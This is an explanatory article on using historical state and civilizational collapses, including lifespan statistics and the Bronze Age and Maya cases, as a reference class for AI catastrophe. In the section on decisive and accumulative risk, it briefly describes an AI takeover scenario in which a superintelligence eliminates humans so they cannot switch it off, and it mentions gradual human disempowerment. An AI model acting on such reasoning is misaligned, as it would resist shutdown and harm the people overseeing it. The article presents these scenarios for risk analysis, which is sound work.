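# Using Historical Civilizational Collapses as a Reference Class for AI Catastrophe

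## What does it mean to judge AI risk by past collapses?

People who try to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes look to past collapses of states and civilizations. They reason that organized societies have often collapsed and advanced AI may threaten the present one, so the historical record should inform estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is, or of how it would unfold. An AI catastrophe here means any event or process, sudden or gradual, in which AI systems are a main cause of death or breakdown on a worldwide scale.

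There are two ways to judge AI risk by past collapses. In a base-rate argument, a forecaster calculates how often states ended over some period and uses that rate as a first estimate for today's society, regardless of why each state ended. This requires a fair count of cases, including the unremarkable ones. In a mechanism argument, an analyst identifies what brought a society down, perhaps a failed harvest, a split in the ruling class or the loss of a trade route, and asks whether AI could set off the same process or a similar one. This can rest on a handful of cases if the explanation of them is right, but it does not produce a numerical estimate by itself.

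### Reference classes and base rates

Base-rate arguments use a method from research on forecasting. A reference class is the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class, per case or per unit of time. A forecaster who predicts from the class takes the "outside view", and one who reasons from the details of the new case takes the "inside view".

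In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that illustrates all four terms. Kahneman was on a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member estimated how long the job would take, and their estimates, the inside view, ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then one of them asked the team's curriculum expert to think of similar teams at the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40 percent of those teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The earlier teams were the reference class, and 40 percent was the base rate of failure. The expert thought the present team was slightly below average compared with the others. The team continued anyway and finished after eight years, and the curriculum was little used.

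Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, divides the method into three steps. The forecaster picks a class "broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be truly comparable", establishes how outcomes were distributed across it, and places the new case in that distribution. For road building, a study for the British Department for Transport used a class of 172 completed projects, four-fifths of which had overrun their budgets by 32 percent or less. A planner willing to accept a one-in-five chance of an overrun should therefore add 32 percent to the estimate, raising a £100 million budget to £132 million. The planner adjusts for details such as the soil, the route and the contractor only if there is evidence that this project is better or worse placed than those in the class.

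A base-rate argument about AI estimates the risk to today's civilization from how often catastrophe occurred in a reference class of other cases. Forecasters disagree about which class to use. It might be every state on record, only large empires, or a set of cases unrelated to states.

### Collapse and the terms around it

A collapse is a large, lasting loss of a society's political organization, economic capacity or population, though scholars differ over which loss matters most. They usually start from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's 1988 definition, reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*, that a society has collapsed when it shows a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". In *Theories and Models*, Roman (2023) describes this complexity as including social ranks, specialized occupations, elites who direct political and economic life from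 a centre, and the means of regulating behaviour, such as the rule of law.

Under a definition like Tainter's, a society can collapse without anyone going hungry. The University of British Columbia's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* objects to this, citing the break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century. Hierarchies fell and systems of government broke down, so the event counts as a collapse in the older sense, yet most people would celebrate it. The paper proposes reserving the word for a loss of a society's collective capacity to meet its population's basic needs.

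Several neighbouring terms overlap with collapse, and the overlap causes trouble when someone moves from a historical count to a claim about AI.

State termination is the date a dataset gives for the end of a state, whether through collapse, conquest or a change of dynasty. For the Aztec empire, that date is 1521, when the Spanish conquistador Hernán Cortés completed its conquest. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's 2025 profile of the existential risk researcher Luke Kemp, reports that Kemp, who has compiled a list of state lifespans, sees the conquest as a transfer of empire. In his view, the Spanish took over a hierarchy that already existed. The end date also doesn't record the epidemics that killed much of Mexico's population in the same century.

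State failure is the breakdown of a modern government's control through civil war, violent regime change or loss of central authority. Somalia is a standard case. The Barre regime fell in 1991, and for years no government ruled the whole country. This loss of organization was plainly a collapse in Tainter's sense, but less clearly one in the UBC researchers' sense. Kemp told Wismayer that over the following decade maternal mortality fell by 30 percent and extreme poverty by 20 percent. He was quoting from memory and added that there are endless caveats, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the difference between the two definitions than for measuring it.

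Mass death can also occur without political collapse. The Black Death killed as much as half of Europe's population in the mid-fourteenth century. England and France were at war before it arrived, and both kingdoms survived and resumed the war after it passed.

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity or disables civilization worldwide, though authors set different thresholds. Even the most famous collapses fall short of that. For example, the Sasanian empire in Persia lasted more than 150 years after the western Roman Empire ended in the fifth century.

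The last term is existential catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes human extinction, a collapse from which humanity can never recover, and a permanent dystopia. History offers no example, so the case that distinguishes this term from the others has to be hypothetical. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes one in which humans stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over civilization's direction. That would be an existential catastrophe even though nothing had collapsed in the ordinary sense. A disaster that killed an extraordinary number of people, however, would not be one if the survivors could still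 rebuild.

### How long, and whether for good

In an October 2026 paper, Sienicki and Sienicki analyze failure modes, tracing the steps by which AI might contribute to disaster and the barriers that would have to fail at each step. They consider three endpoints, which are extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse and permanent disempowerment. They define civilizational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the organizational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain contemporary global civilization, but they set no numerical threshold. Anyone applying the definition has to name the functions that matter, measure their loss and say what would count as recovering them.

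The definition does not specify whether the loss is permanent, and the paper treats duration and recoverability as separate matters. A collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable. Failure to recover by a given date does not prove that recovery is impossible; proving that would require a reason why the survivors could never reorganize. Recovery also would not have to bring back today's institutions or machines, as long as people regained the capacities for "a viable human civilizational future".

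The authors put the relation between catastrophe and permanent loss into a formula. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and let Q be the probability that humanity avoids all three endpoints once C has happened. Then:

P(existential outcome) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without C)

Suppose, with invented figures, that C has a probability of 20 percent and that humanity would avoid the endpoints nine times in ten. The first term is then 2 percent. The second term covers routes without such a catastrophe, such as a slow transfer of decisions to machines that ends in permanent disempowerment, and the paper warns against dropping it without saying so. The paper gives no estimates of its own, but a forecaster who trusted the frequency of past collapses would use it to estimate P(C), and evidence about how societies rebuilt would inform Q.

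### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides the AI catastrophes people imagine into two broad kinds, decisive and accumulative.

The decisive hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events, above all a takeover by AI systems far more capable than people. Its best-known illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such a machine might eliminate humans so that they cannot switch it off, or use their bodies as raw material. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so the danger does not depend on the goal being sinister. Kasirzadeh finds the same emphasis on suddenness in Ord, who takes an existential catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than an accumulation of bad events.

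Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken a society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh describes this process using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance, such as an error in one AI model, spreads through the connections between systems, and feedback amplifies it, as when other models build on the faulty output. Past a certain threshold, another small disturbance changes the state of the whole system.

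Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated images and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Attackers have turned household devices into networks that can strike power grids, and small private laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as autocracies, and people censor themselves whether or not they are being monitored. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Researchers usually call these harms social or ethical risks of AI and tend to discuss them separately from existential risk. Kasirzadeh argues that such harms can compound through the economy, politics and the military until the whole system is fragile, much as individually minor emissions add up to climate change.

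Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had made a related argument two years earlier, using Ord's notion of an existential risk factor. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, but need not be a catastrophe itself. War between great powers is the usual example, since it could push the combatants towards nuclear or biological weapons. They propose that existing AI is already a risk factor because it shifts power between states, companies and citizens and damages the flow of reliable information. Their argument does not depend on machines having human-level general intelligence.

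Historical arguments about mechanisms are most directly relevant to the accumulative hypothesis, because some accounts of past collapse also describe gradual weakening followed by a trigger. In Kemp's account, inequality and competition for status weaken a society over generations, and then a rebellion or a change in the climate causes it to collapse. The slow loss of human control that Sienicki and Sienicki describe does not exactly fit either of Kasirzadeh's hypotheses, because it might never include a triggering event.

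### The question in late 2026

Estimates of AI risk were a subject of public debate by the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons included the dangers of losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. In the same month, the historian Niall Ferguson's *AIpocalypse Now* (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Ferguson also reported the opposing view of the investor David Sacks, who suspected the AI companies of wanting to form a cartel. On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree on a principle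 that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

A figure like Hubinger's is a personal judgement, and readers who want to check it against something outside the AI industry may well look to history. However, in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a "fixed, random probability of disaster", because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The essay is not about collapsed states, but the same objection applies to a base rate drawn from them. A base rate summarizes what happened across many cases, while Amodei is interested in what people can change in this one.

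Researchers on global risk were using the history of collapse well before this. An early example is David Manheim's short history from 2020, which runs from Mesopotamia through Rome to the West African empires of Ghana, Mali and Songhai. Manheim did not settle how often societies collapse, but stressed that a global collapse, unlike past ones, might leave no outsiders to take over. The 2023 volume *How Worlds Collapse* includes chapters by Tainter and Kemp, and one by Haydn Belfield on collapse, recovery and existential risk. *The People's History of Collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that regularly covers global risk, draws on its writer's years of reading in this literature. It argues that inequality makes societies fragile and that the present global system may be weaker than it looks.

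Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) combines both forms of the inference. It draws on a list of 300 states and how long each lasted, and it offers a theory of why they fell. Kemp then applies the theory to a single interconnected world, counts AI among the hazards people have created, and concludes that the world's most likely future is "self-termination".

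## How often have states ended, and what do the datasets count?

To calculate how often states end, a researcher needs a list of states, their start and end dates, and a way to turn those lifespans into a yearly risk. Researchers disagree about whether the risk changes as a state gets older, and the answer depends partly on which states they list and what they count as an ending.

### From lifespans to a yearly risk

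The hazard rate is the probability that something ends in the next unit of time, given that it has lasted until now. A state with a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year has one chance in 200 of ending in the coming year.

In the simplest model the hazard rate never changes. Lifespans then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of states still standing after t years is:

S(t) = exp(−λt)

Here λ (lambda) is the hazard rate, and the average lifespan in this model is 1/λ. If states last 200 years on average, λ is 0.5 percent a year, and the chance that a given state ends within a century is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39 percent. Adding up a hundred yearly risks of 0.5 percent overstates this chance at 50 percent, because each year's risk applies only if the state has survived until then.

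The average lifespan is longer than the typical one. With a mean of 200 years, half of all states end within 139 years, while about 8 percent last beyond 500 and pull the average up. The distribution is also "memoryless", which means that a state's risk of ending doesn't depend on its age. A state that has lasted 300 years has the same 39 percent chance of ending in the next century as a new one.

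*Here today, gone tomorrow* describes Haywood's work with Estate Khmaladze and Ray Brownrigg on the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. Although emperors aged like anyone else, their reigns ended at a constant rate, however long they had already ruled. The half-life of a reign was ten years, which corresponds to a hazard of about 7 percent a year.

A person's risk of dying, by contrast, roughly doubles every six to seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Risk can also fall with age. Roman recounts Nassim Taleb's idea, generalized from the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, that human ventures, including civilizations, grow more robust the longer they last. A forecaster judging an old state's prospects therefore needs to know how risk changed with age as well as how long states lasted on average.

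### Constant risk among empires

Much of the statistical work on this question starts from data the political scientist Rein Taagepera compiled in the 1970s. *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978) tabulated how the areas of about 30 of the best-known empires and states changed between 3000 and 600 BCE, and derived an "adulthood" date and a duration for 20 of them. A second survey extended this work to 600 CE.

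Few empires have a clear first or last day, and measuring them by area avoids this problem. Fix (2025), in *The half life of empire*, likewise points out that imperial power emerges gradually and then fades, and so measures an empire's lifespan as the time it spends above half of its peak. Lifespans measured this way can be much shorter than those in history books. In Taagepera's data, Rome lasts four centuries and Byzantium three and a half.

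In 2011 Samuel Arbesman found that the durations of 41 of Taagepera's empires, dating from 3000 BCE to 600 CE, roughly followed an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years, so an empire's risk of ending did not depend on its age. The implied risk is 0.45 percent a year, or 37 percent a century. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints the data, in which 14 of the 41 empires lasted less than a century and six lasted four centuries or more. A constant risk with a mean duration of 220 years predicts about 15 and seven.

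The *Discover* article also finds that later empires were slightly shorter-lived, but the correlation is only −0.23, so an empire's date accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in duration. This weak trend gives some support to treating empires three thousand years apart as one class, at least up to 600 CE.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test on 168 empires from the past five thousand years, using a database that the economists Gokmen, Vermeulen and Vézina built to study trade. These empires lasted 298 years on average, or 277 without the few that lasted more than 1,500 years. In an exponential distribution, the standard deviation equals the mean, and the median is about 69 percent of the mean. Ciliberti's data come close to both, with a standard deviation of 310 years and a median of 210.

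Ciliberti then ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the predicted one. The p-value was 0.71, so a gap of that size would be unsurprising if the hazard were constant. As Ciliberti acknowledges, a high p-value doesn't prove the model right. The test was also easier to pass because the model's single parameter, the mean, was estimated from the same data. Still, the exponential model was consistent with a dataset four times the size of Arbesman's. The longer average lifespan lowers the implied risk to 0.34 percent a year, or 29 percent a century.

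*Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper about how long alien civilizations might last, provides a third estimate. It reports that an exponential distribution with a mean of 336 years fits the lifespans in a list of past human civilizations well, though the list is neither representative nor unbiased. That would put a civilization's risk of ending at 26 percent a century.

### Rising risk among states

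*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found a different pattern in a larger list. It applied survival analysis, the statistical method used to study deaths in organisms and failures in machines, to premodern states. Its main source was the Mortality of States dataset (MOROS), which co-author Luke Kemp had assembled. The analysis used 324 states from between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE. Marten Scheffer, the ecologist who led the study, said in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that it stopped at 1800 because many later states still exist and the dynamics of states have become fundamentally different in modern times.

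The team found that a state's risk of termination rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then stabilized. Because the risk stopped rising, a few old states could last for a very long time, which could not happen if the risk kept rising with age, as people's risk of death does.

*A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* (Wand 2024) explains why Scheffer and colleagues fitted a "Saturating Risk" model, in which a state's hazard of ending starts low and climbs to a plateau. If the hazard were constant, very short lifespans would be the most common, because the number of states left to end is greatest at the start. In the data, the most common lifespan is around 200 years, and fewer states end young than a constant hazard predicts. The Saturating Risk model scored better than several alternatives on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a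 close fit and penalizes extra parameters.

*Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (BBC, 2025), by Kemp and co-authors, discusses some obvious objections that the researchers tried to rule out. Ruling dynasties tend to be short-lived and often end in succession disputes, so the team reran the analysis without them, and the ageing trend remained. Where historians disagree about dates, the team used both upper and lower estimates. They also analyzed 291 societies from Seshat, a databank that historians and archaeologists maintain, and found a similar pattern. Scheffer told *Resource* that a state's form of government made very little difference to its chances of survival.

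The base rate depends a good deal on how the hazard changes with a state's age. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hazard rises steadily from zero at a state's foundation to 1 percent a year at age 200, then stays constant. The average lifespan is then about 186 years, close to the 200 years of the earlier example. But a new state has a 22 percent chance of ending within a century, while a state that has already reached 200 has a 63 percent chance. Under a constant hazard with a mean lifespan of 200 years, both would have a 39 percent chance. A forecaster who believes the hazard rises with age has to decide how old today's society is, and it isn't obvious whether to count from the founding of a particular government, the industrial revolution or some other date.

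Scheffer and colleagues propose four mechanisms that could make states more fragile over time: environmental degradation, increasing complexity, growing inequality, and extractive institutions, which channel wealth from the population to those in power. The BBC article adds conflict between elites and the possibility that disease and violence increase as cities become more crowded. All of these can build up over generations, which roughly matches the timescale of the hazard curve. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, told Washington State University that droughts and other catastrophes are often just triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics.

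The lifespans do not favor any one of these mechanisms, and Scheffer told *Resource* that one cannot tell from the statistical pattern why states ended. The team's other evidence concerns "critical slowing down", the tendency of a system near a tipping point to recover more slowly from disturbances. Researchers have found it among the first farmers of Neolithic Europe and among the Pueblo maize farmers of the American Southwest, who went through crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 CE. Shortly before a collapse, both populations recovered more slowly from shocks such as drought. This is suggestive, but Neolithic farmers did not live in states, and data of this kind do not exist for most of the states on the list.

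### Why the results differ

Arbesman had only 41 cases, too few to detect a moderate change in risk with age. The small sample can't be the whole explanation, because Ciliberti had 168 empires and still found a good fit to a constant hazard. But Ciliberti tested only whether the exponential model, which assumes a constant hazard, was compatible with the data. Scheffer and colleagues used a harder test, comparing it with rival models. Ciliberti's paper therefore doesn't show whether a model with rising risk would have fitted the 168 empires even better.

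The lists also count a state's age from different points. Ciliberti defines an empire as a ruling polity with one or more subordinate ones, so a state has usually been expanding for some time before it qualifies. The average empire in that database starts at about two-thirds of its eventual maximum size, and Ciliberti infers that growth began about a generation earlier. If young states are safer, a late start leaves out some of their safest years and makes the hazard appear to rise less with age. A delay of 30 years is too short to hide a rise lasting two centuries, but it could account for part of the difference.

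The ageing pattern could also come from gaps in the records. Wand shows that a constant hazard, combined with a lower chance that short-lived states enter the dataset, fits MOROS about as well as the Saturating Risk model does. Wand presents this as a warning about the data and does not claim to have refuted Scheffer and colleagues, but it means we cannot conclude from the curve alone that states age.

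The choice of model affects whether a Chinese dynasty's risk of ending appears to rise or fall with age. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, cites a study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lifespans followed a power law, a distribution in which very long lifespans are more common than under an exponential. A power law would normally imply that risk falls with age. Chi Xu, who co-wrote the ageing study, instead emphasizes that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of about 300 years, which suggests that risk rises. With so few dynasties, a handful of unusually long or short ones can change the result.

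The most recent work on the question uses territory instead of lifespans. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, fitted one equation to the growth and decline of 14 empires, mostly using Taagepera's areas. If x is an empire's area as a share of its maximum, the equation is:

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − exp(αt))

In this equation, r sets the pace of expansion, and the exponential term represents the burden of administration and coordination, which the authors call the "chronophage", or time-eater. Decline is built into the model because this burden grows every year until it outweighs the gains from expansion and the empire shrinks. For the British Empire, the fitted burden grows by about 7 percent a year. The authors point out that the Colonial Service grew at a similar rate, from roughly 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000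 posts in 1954.

This account of ageing is more definite than Scheffer and colleagues', but the evidence for it is weaker. It comes from fourteen well-known empires that rose and fell, which are not representative of states in general. Roman and colleagues also removed some sudden changes from the data before fitting the curve, which made a smooth decline easier to fit. They reasoned that these changes probably reflected record-keeping conventions, but one was the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90 percent of its area between 1820 and 1822, around the time Brazil became independent.

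Ciliberti measures an empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered, and by that measure decline looks less gradual. Empires that lasted less than three centuries grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they ended. Longer-lived empires shrank noticeably first but were still large at the end. On this evidence, many empires ended without a long territorial decline as a warning. But counting modern countries is a crude measure, and an empire could have been losing tax revenue or the loyalty of its provinces while its borders did not change.

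The firmest result in this literature is that states last two to three centuries on average, since this figure appears in lists that researchers compiled for different purposes. It is still unclear whether the risk of ending rises with a state's age. There is enough evidence of a rise to make constant risk a poor default assumption, but Wand's result makes it hard to rely on the exact curve.

### What MOROS counts as a state and as an ending

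MOROS is the largest of these datasets. Its full version covers more than 440 states, from Egypt's first dynasties around 3100 BCE to 2021. In its documentation, Kemp defines a state as a set of centralized institutions that use coercion to extract resources from the people of a bounded territory and to impose rules on them. To qualify, a polity needed an apparatus capable of imposing rules, authority that did not rest on a ruler's charisma, and continuous rule over more than one city. Kemp also considered how far experts agreed that it was a state. The dataset therefore excludes city-states, stateless societies, and looser units such as "civilizations".

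Kemp and a research assistant, Oscar Rousham, took most of the entries from four sources: Taagepera's surveys, Seshat, the *Encyclopedia of Empire* (2016), and the Correlates of War Project, which covers states after 1815. They checked most of the entries against other literature and added 22 more, mainly Chinese dynasties and Korean kingdoms. Because some entries came from Seshat, the two databases in the ageing study overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent lists would be.

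The dates record rough agreement among experts about when a state began and ended, not the point at which population, territory or tax revenue fell below some threshold. Specialists in different fields may disagree about what ends a state, so estimates of its lifespan can differ by centuries. Counting from the division of the Roman Empire in 395, the Byzantine Empire lasted 1,058 years if it ended when the Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453, 809 years if it ended when crusaders sacked the city in 1204, and about 250 years if the decisive event was the loss of territory to the Islamic caliphates in the seventh century.

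Kemp's rules for endings matter even more. An entry in MOROS can end with the breakdown of political, economic and social institutions, but it can also end with a change of political form, such as Rome's shift from republic to empire, or a change of dynasty, including one that followed a coup. In 960, for example, the general Zhao Kuangyin seized the throne of the Later Zhou dynasty and founded the Song, which kept the same capital and many of the same officials. Under a rule that treats each dynasty as a separate state, one state ended that year and another began. In Mycenaean Greece, government, writing and monumental building disappeared for a long time and the population fell, and that collapse also counts as an ending.

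Some famous collapses are missing. Kemp left out 30 polities, either because it was unclear whether they were states or because their dates were highly uncertain or contested. These include the Maya, Minoan Crete, the Indus Valley civilization, the Moche of Peru and Rapa Nui (Easter Island). The exclusions are sensible for a study of lifespans, which requires dates, but they remove several of the cases people usually have in mind when they talk about the collapse of civilizations.

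Other datasets treat the same places differently. Elam, in what is now Iran, lasts 1,000 years in Arbesman's data and around 2,000 in Ciliberti's, while Kemp excludes it. Ciliberti lists the Republic of Venice among the five longest-lived empires, at just over 1,000 years, but Kemp excludes the Venetian Empire. Ciliberti's database treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but lists every Chinese dynasty separately. Treating China the same way as Rome would replace many ordinary lifespans with one or two very long ones.

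### Turnover and collapse

The rates in these studies mostly measure turnover, meaning how often one government, dynasty or imperial order gave way to another, and only some of those endings were collapses. To estimate the rate of collapse, a forecaster would have to multiply the hazard rate by the share of endings that were collapses. If that share were a quarter, a hazard of 0.5 percent a year would shrink to 0.125 percent, and the risk over a century would fall from 39 percent to about 12 percent. If it were a tenth, the risk over a century would be about 5 percent. Both shares are invented, because MOROS does not yet record what each ending involved. Kemp lists distinguishing collapse from elite replacement as one of the next steps for the dataset.

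Even a reliable estimate of the share of recorded endings that were collapses would omit the Maya and the Indus cities, so collapse could be more frequent than such a calculation suggests. The choice of cases also affects how to read the ageing curve. If a state's risk of ending rises for two centuries, it might be getting more likely to collapse or only more likely to change hands. Scheffer and colleagues left out dynasties in one of their checks, which removes many of the mildest endings but still counts conquests and changes of political form.

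## What happened in the Bronze Age, Maya and Roman collapses?

Case histories can show what people lost when a state fell, how long the loss lasted and who escaped it, which the state's end date alone cannot. Writers on collapse most often discuss three cases. Around 1200 BCE, several palace states of the eastern Mediterranean disappeared. Between the eighth and eleventh centuries CE, royal government failed in one Maya city after another. In the fifth century CE, the western half of the Roman Empire broke up. Archaeologists and historians still disagree about what caused these events, and some doubt that "collapse" is the right word for what most people lived through.

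### The Late Bronze Age

In the thirteenth century BCE, four large states dominated the Near East: Egypt, Assyria, Babylonia and the Hittite Empire in Anatolia, now Turkey. Smaller palace kingdoms, which archaeologists call Mycenaean, governed much of Greece and Crete, and trading cities such as Ugarit on the Syrian coast connected the region. In A Collection of Unmitigated Pedantry's *Collections* (2026), the historian Bret Devereaux explains that these rivals needed one another because their large armies used bronze, an alloy of copper and tin, and the two metals hardly ever occur in the same place. Every palace therefore depended on long-distance trade, though most farmers depended on it much less because they lived on what they grew.

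This order broke down within about fifty years. Devereaux dates the destruction of sites across the region to roughly 1220–1170 BCE. The Mycenaean palaces and the Hittite Empire disappeared, and Ugarit burned and never recovered. Egypt survived but lost its territories in the Levant over the following decades. Assyria and Babylonia, farther from the Mediterranean, also survived, although Babylonia changed dynasties in the mid-twelfth century.

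Even where states fell, the damage was uneven. Many towns escaped destruction, and some hardly declined. At Tiryns, in southern Greece, the palace fell, but the town around it declined more slowly or later. Devereaux considers the Bronze Age collapse the closest the ancient Mediterranean came to an end of civilization, worse than the fall of western Rome but less total than scholars once thought.

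Greece was among the worst-affected areas. Mycenaean scribes had used their script, Linear B, almost entirely for palace accounts, so writing disappeared along with the palaces. Greeks didn't write again until they adopted an alphabet about four centuries later. Cyprus recovered sooner. According to *Environmental Roots of the Late Bronze Age Crisis*, the region's old pattern of settlement and government had disappeared by 1100 BCE, but a burst of economic activity followed, and new centres of population and power developed on the island.

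Historians long blamed the Bronze Age collapse on the "Sea Peoples", a modern name for groups of seaborne raiders and migrants who appear in Egyptian texts. In an inscription of about 1188 or 1177 BCE, depending on the chronology, the pharaoh Ramesses III claimed that they had swept away the Hittites and others before attacking Egypt. Raiders certainly existed, since the last king of Ugarit wrote to the king of Cyprus that enemy ships had come and burned his towns. But Ramesses had good reason to exaggerate the strength of enemies he said he had beaten, and the remains of the Hittite capital, Hattusa, don't fit his account. *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* (Manning, Kocik and colleagues, 2023) reports that excavators now think the royal administration emptied the city and left before it burned. Some of the Sea Peoples may themselves have been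 fleeing hunger or war, in which case their raids were partly a result of the collapse.

The best-known recent account is *1177 B.C.* (2014), in which the archaeologist Eric Cline argues that no single shock was enough to cause the Bronze Age collapse. Drought, famine, earthquakes, raids and internal revolts struck within a few decades. Because the palaces relied on each other for metals and luxury goods, trouble in one state spread to its partners. *Earliest millet cultivation reflects steppe connections, dietary flexibility, and resilience*, a study of farming in northern Greece, similarly attributes the fall of the Mycenaean palaces to drought, migration, unstable trade and earthquakes.

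Almost any combination of shocks would fit such an account. To test it, archaeologists would need to know which state failed first and what its partners lost as a result, but they can rarely date a burnt palace that precisely. Heavy dependence on trade also did not always lead to collapse. Tyre, Sidon and the other Phoenician ports, on the coast of modern Lebanon, relied on trade, yet they survived the crisis and later expanded across the Mediterranean.

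Drought is the only item on the list that researchers can now date almost to the year, at least for the Hittites. Manning and colleagues studied juniper timbers from Gordion, about 230 kilometres west of Hattusa. Junipers there grow narrow rings when late spring and summer are dry, and the grain harvest also depends on rain in those months. The team ranked 701 years by ring width and treated the narrowest 6.25 percent as years of probable harvest failure. They chose that cut-off because the nearest modern weather station, in the same share of years, records less than 250 millimetres of rain, roughly the minimum for growing cereals.

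Three such years came in a row in 1198–1196 BCE, give or take three years. The team also measured carbon isotopes in four of the trees. A tree short of water closes the pores in its leaves, which changes the mix of carbon isotopes in its wood. These measurements pointed to a longer dry period, from about 1230 to 1192 BCE, with the three extreme years near its end.

Farmers in the region planned for one bad year, and three in a row would probably have exhausted their stores. Hattusa was far from the sea, and nobody could have moved enough grain overland to feed it. Cereals were also the main source of taxes, so failed harvests would have made it hard for the government to pay and feed its soldiers. The timing also fits, since the last known Hittite king, Suppiluliuma II, came to the throne around 1207 BCE and no successor appears in any record.

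However, the same tree rings show another run of three extremely dry years in 1494–1492 BCE, when the Hittite kingdom was about 150 years old, and the kingdom lasted for three more centuries. A drought of this kind was evidently not enough on its own to destroy it. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish direct causation, but conclude that the later drought contributed to the empire's break-up alongside other, probably human, causes. Political tensions inside the empire had been growing for decades by then.

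Parts of Hittite political and cultural life continued in much smaller successor states in southeastern Anatolia and northern Syria. Assyria conquered the last of these in the late eighth century BCE. Elsewhere, new peoples came to power. The Biblical Archaeology Society's *Drought and the Fall of the Hittite Empire* names the Israelites and the Arameans among those whose kingdoms arose after the long "dark age".

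### The Classic Maya

In the eighth century, the Maya had dozens of kingdoms rather than a single empire, spread across the lowlands of what are now Guatemala, Belize, southern Mexico and western Honduras. Their kings put up stone monuments carved with dates, which allow archaeologists to follow the end of royal government city by city. The last known dates are 799 at Palenque, 822 at Copán, 869 at Tikal and 909 at Toniná. Anyone living at the time would have seen a few kingdoms fail in each generation while others nearby were still building.

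People could still live in a Maya city after it stopped building monuments. *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico* (James, Carolin and colleagues, 2025) interprets the end of monument-building as a sign that a political system was declining. In the south, though, the population also fell steeply during the ninth and tenth centuries, and forest eventually covered most of the great cities.

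Some northern cities were growing at the same time. Uxmal and its neighbours in the Puuc hills of Yucatán had a building boom between about 850 and 925, and Chichén Itzá flourished into the late tenth century. Some southerners may have moved north, although nobody knows how many. This growth is hard to explain if drought alone caused the collapse, because the north was the driest part of the Maya lowlands.

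The evidence that droughts occurred is nevertheless strong. Lake sediments and stalagmites from several places show repeated dry spells between about 800 and 1000. James and colleagues worked out how long those in northwestern Yucatán lasted, using a stalagmite from a cave near Tecoh that grew a visible layer about a millimetre thick each year. They took about twelve samples from every layer and measured their oxygen isotopes, which vary with rainfall, to distinguish the wet season, on which the maize crop depends, from the rest of the year. They could measure a drought's length precisely by counting layers, but its calendar dates have a margin of error of six years either way.

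The team counted a year as dry if its wet-season reading was more than one standard deviation drier than average. Between 871 and 1021 there were eight droughts of at least three consecutive dry years. One began in 894 and lasted four years, and was followed by a single wet year and then five more dry ones. The longest lasted 13 years, from 929 to 942. Historical records for the region between 1500 and 1900 contain no drought longer than ten years.

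James and colleagues cite research on the plants of the Yucatán Peninsula estimating that several missed wet seasons in a row would reduce the available edible species by 89 percent, and that maize, beans and squash would all yield too little. In the colonial period, the Maya lost an estimated 20 to 50 percent of their population to famines that followed droughts. These famines show that drought could kill many people in the region, but they may overstate the danger to the earlier cities, since people in the seventeenth century were also living with European diseases and Spanish demands for labour and tribute.

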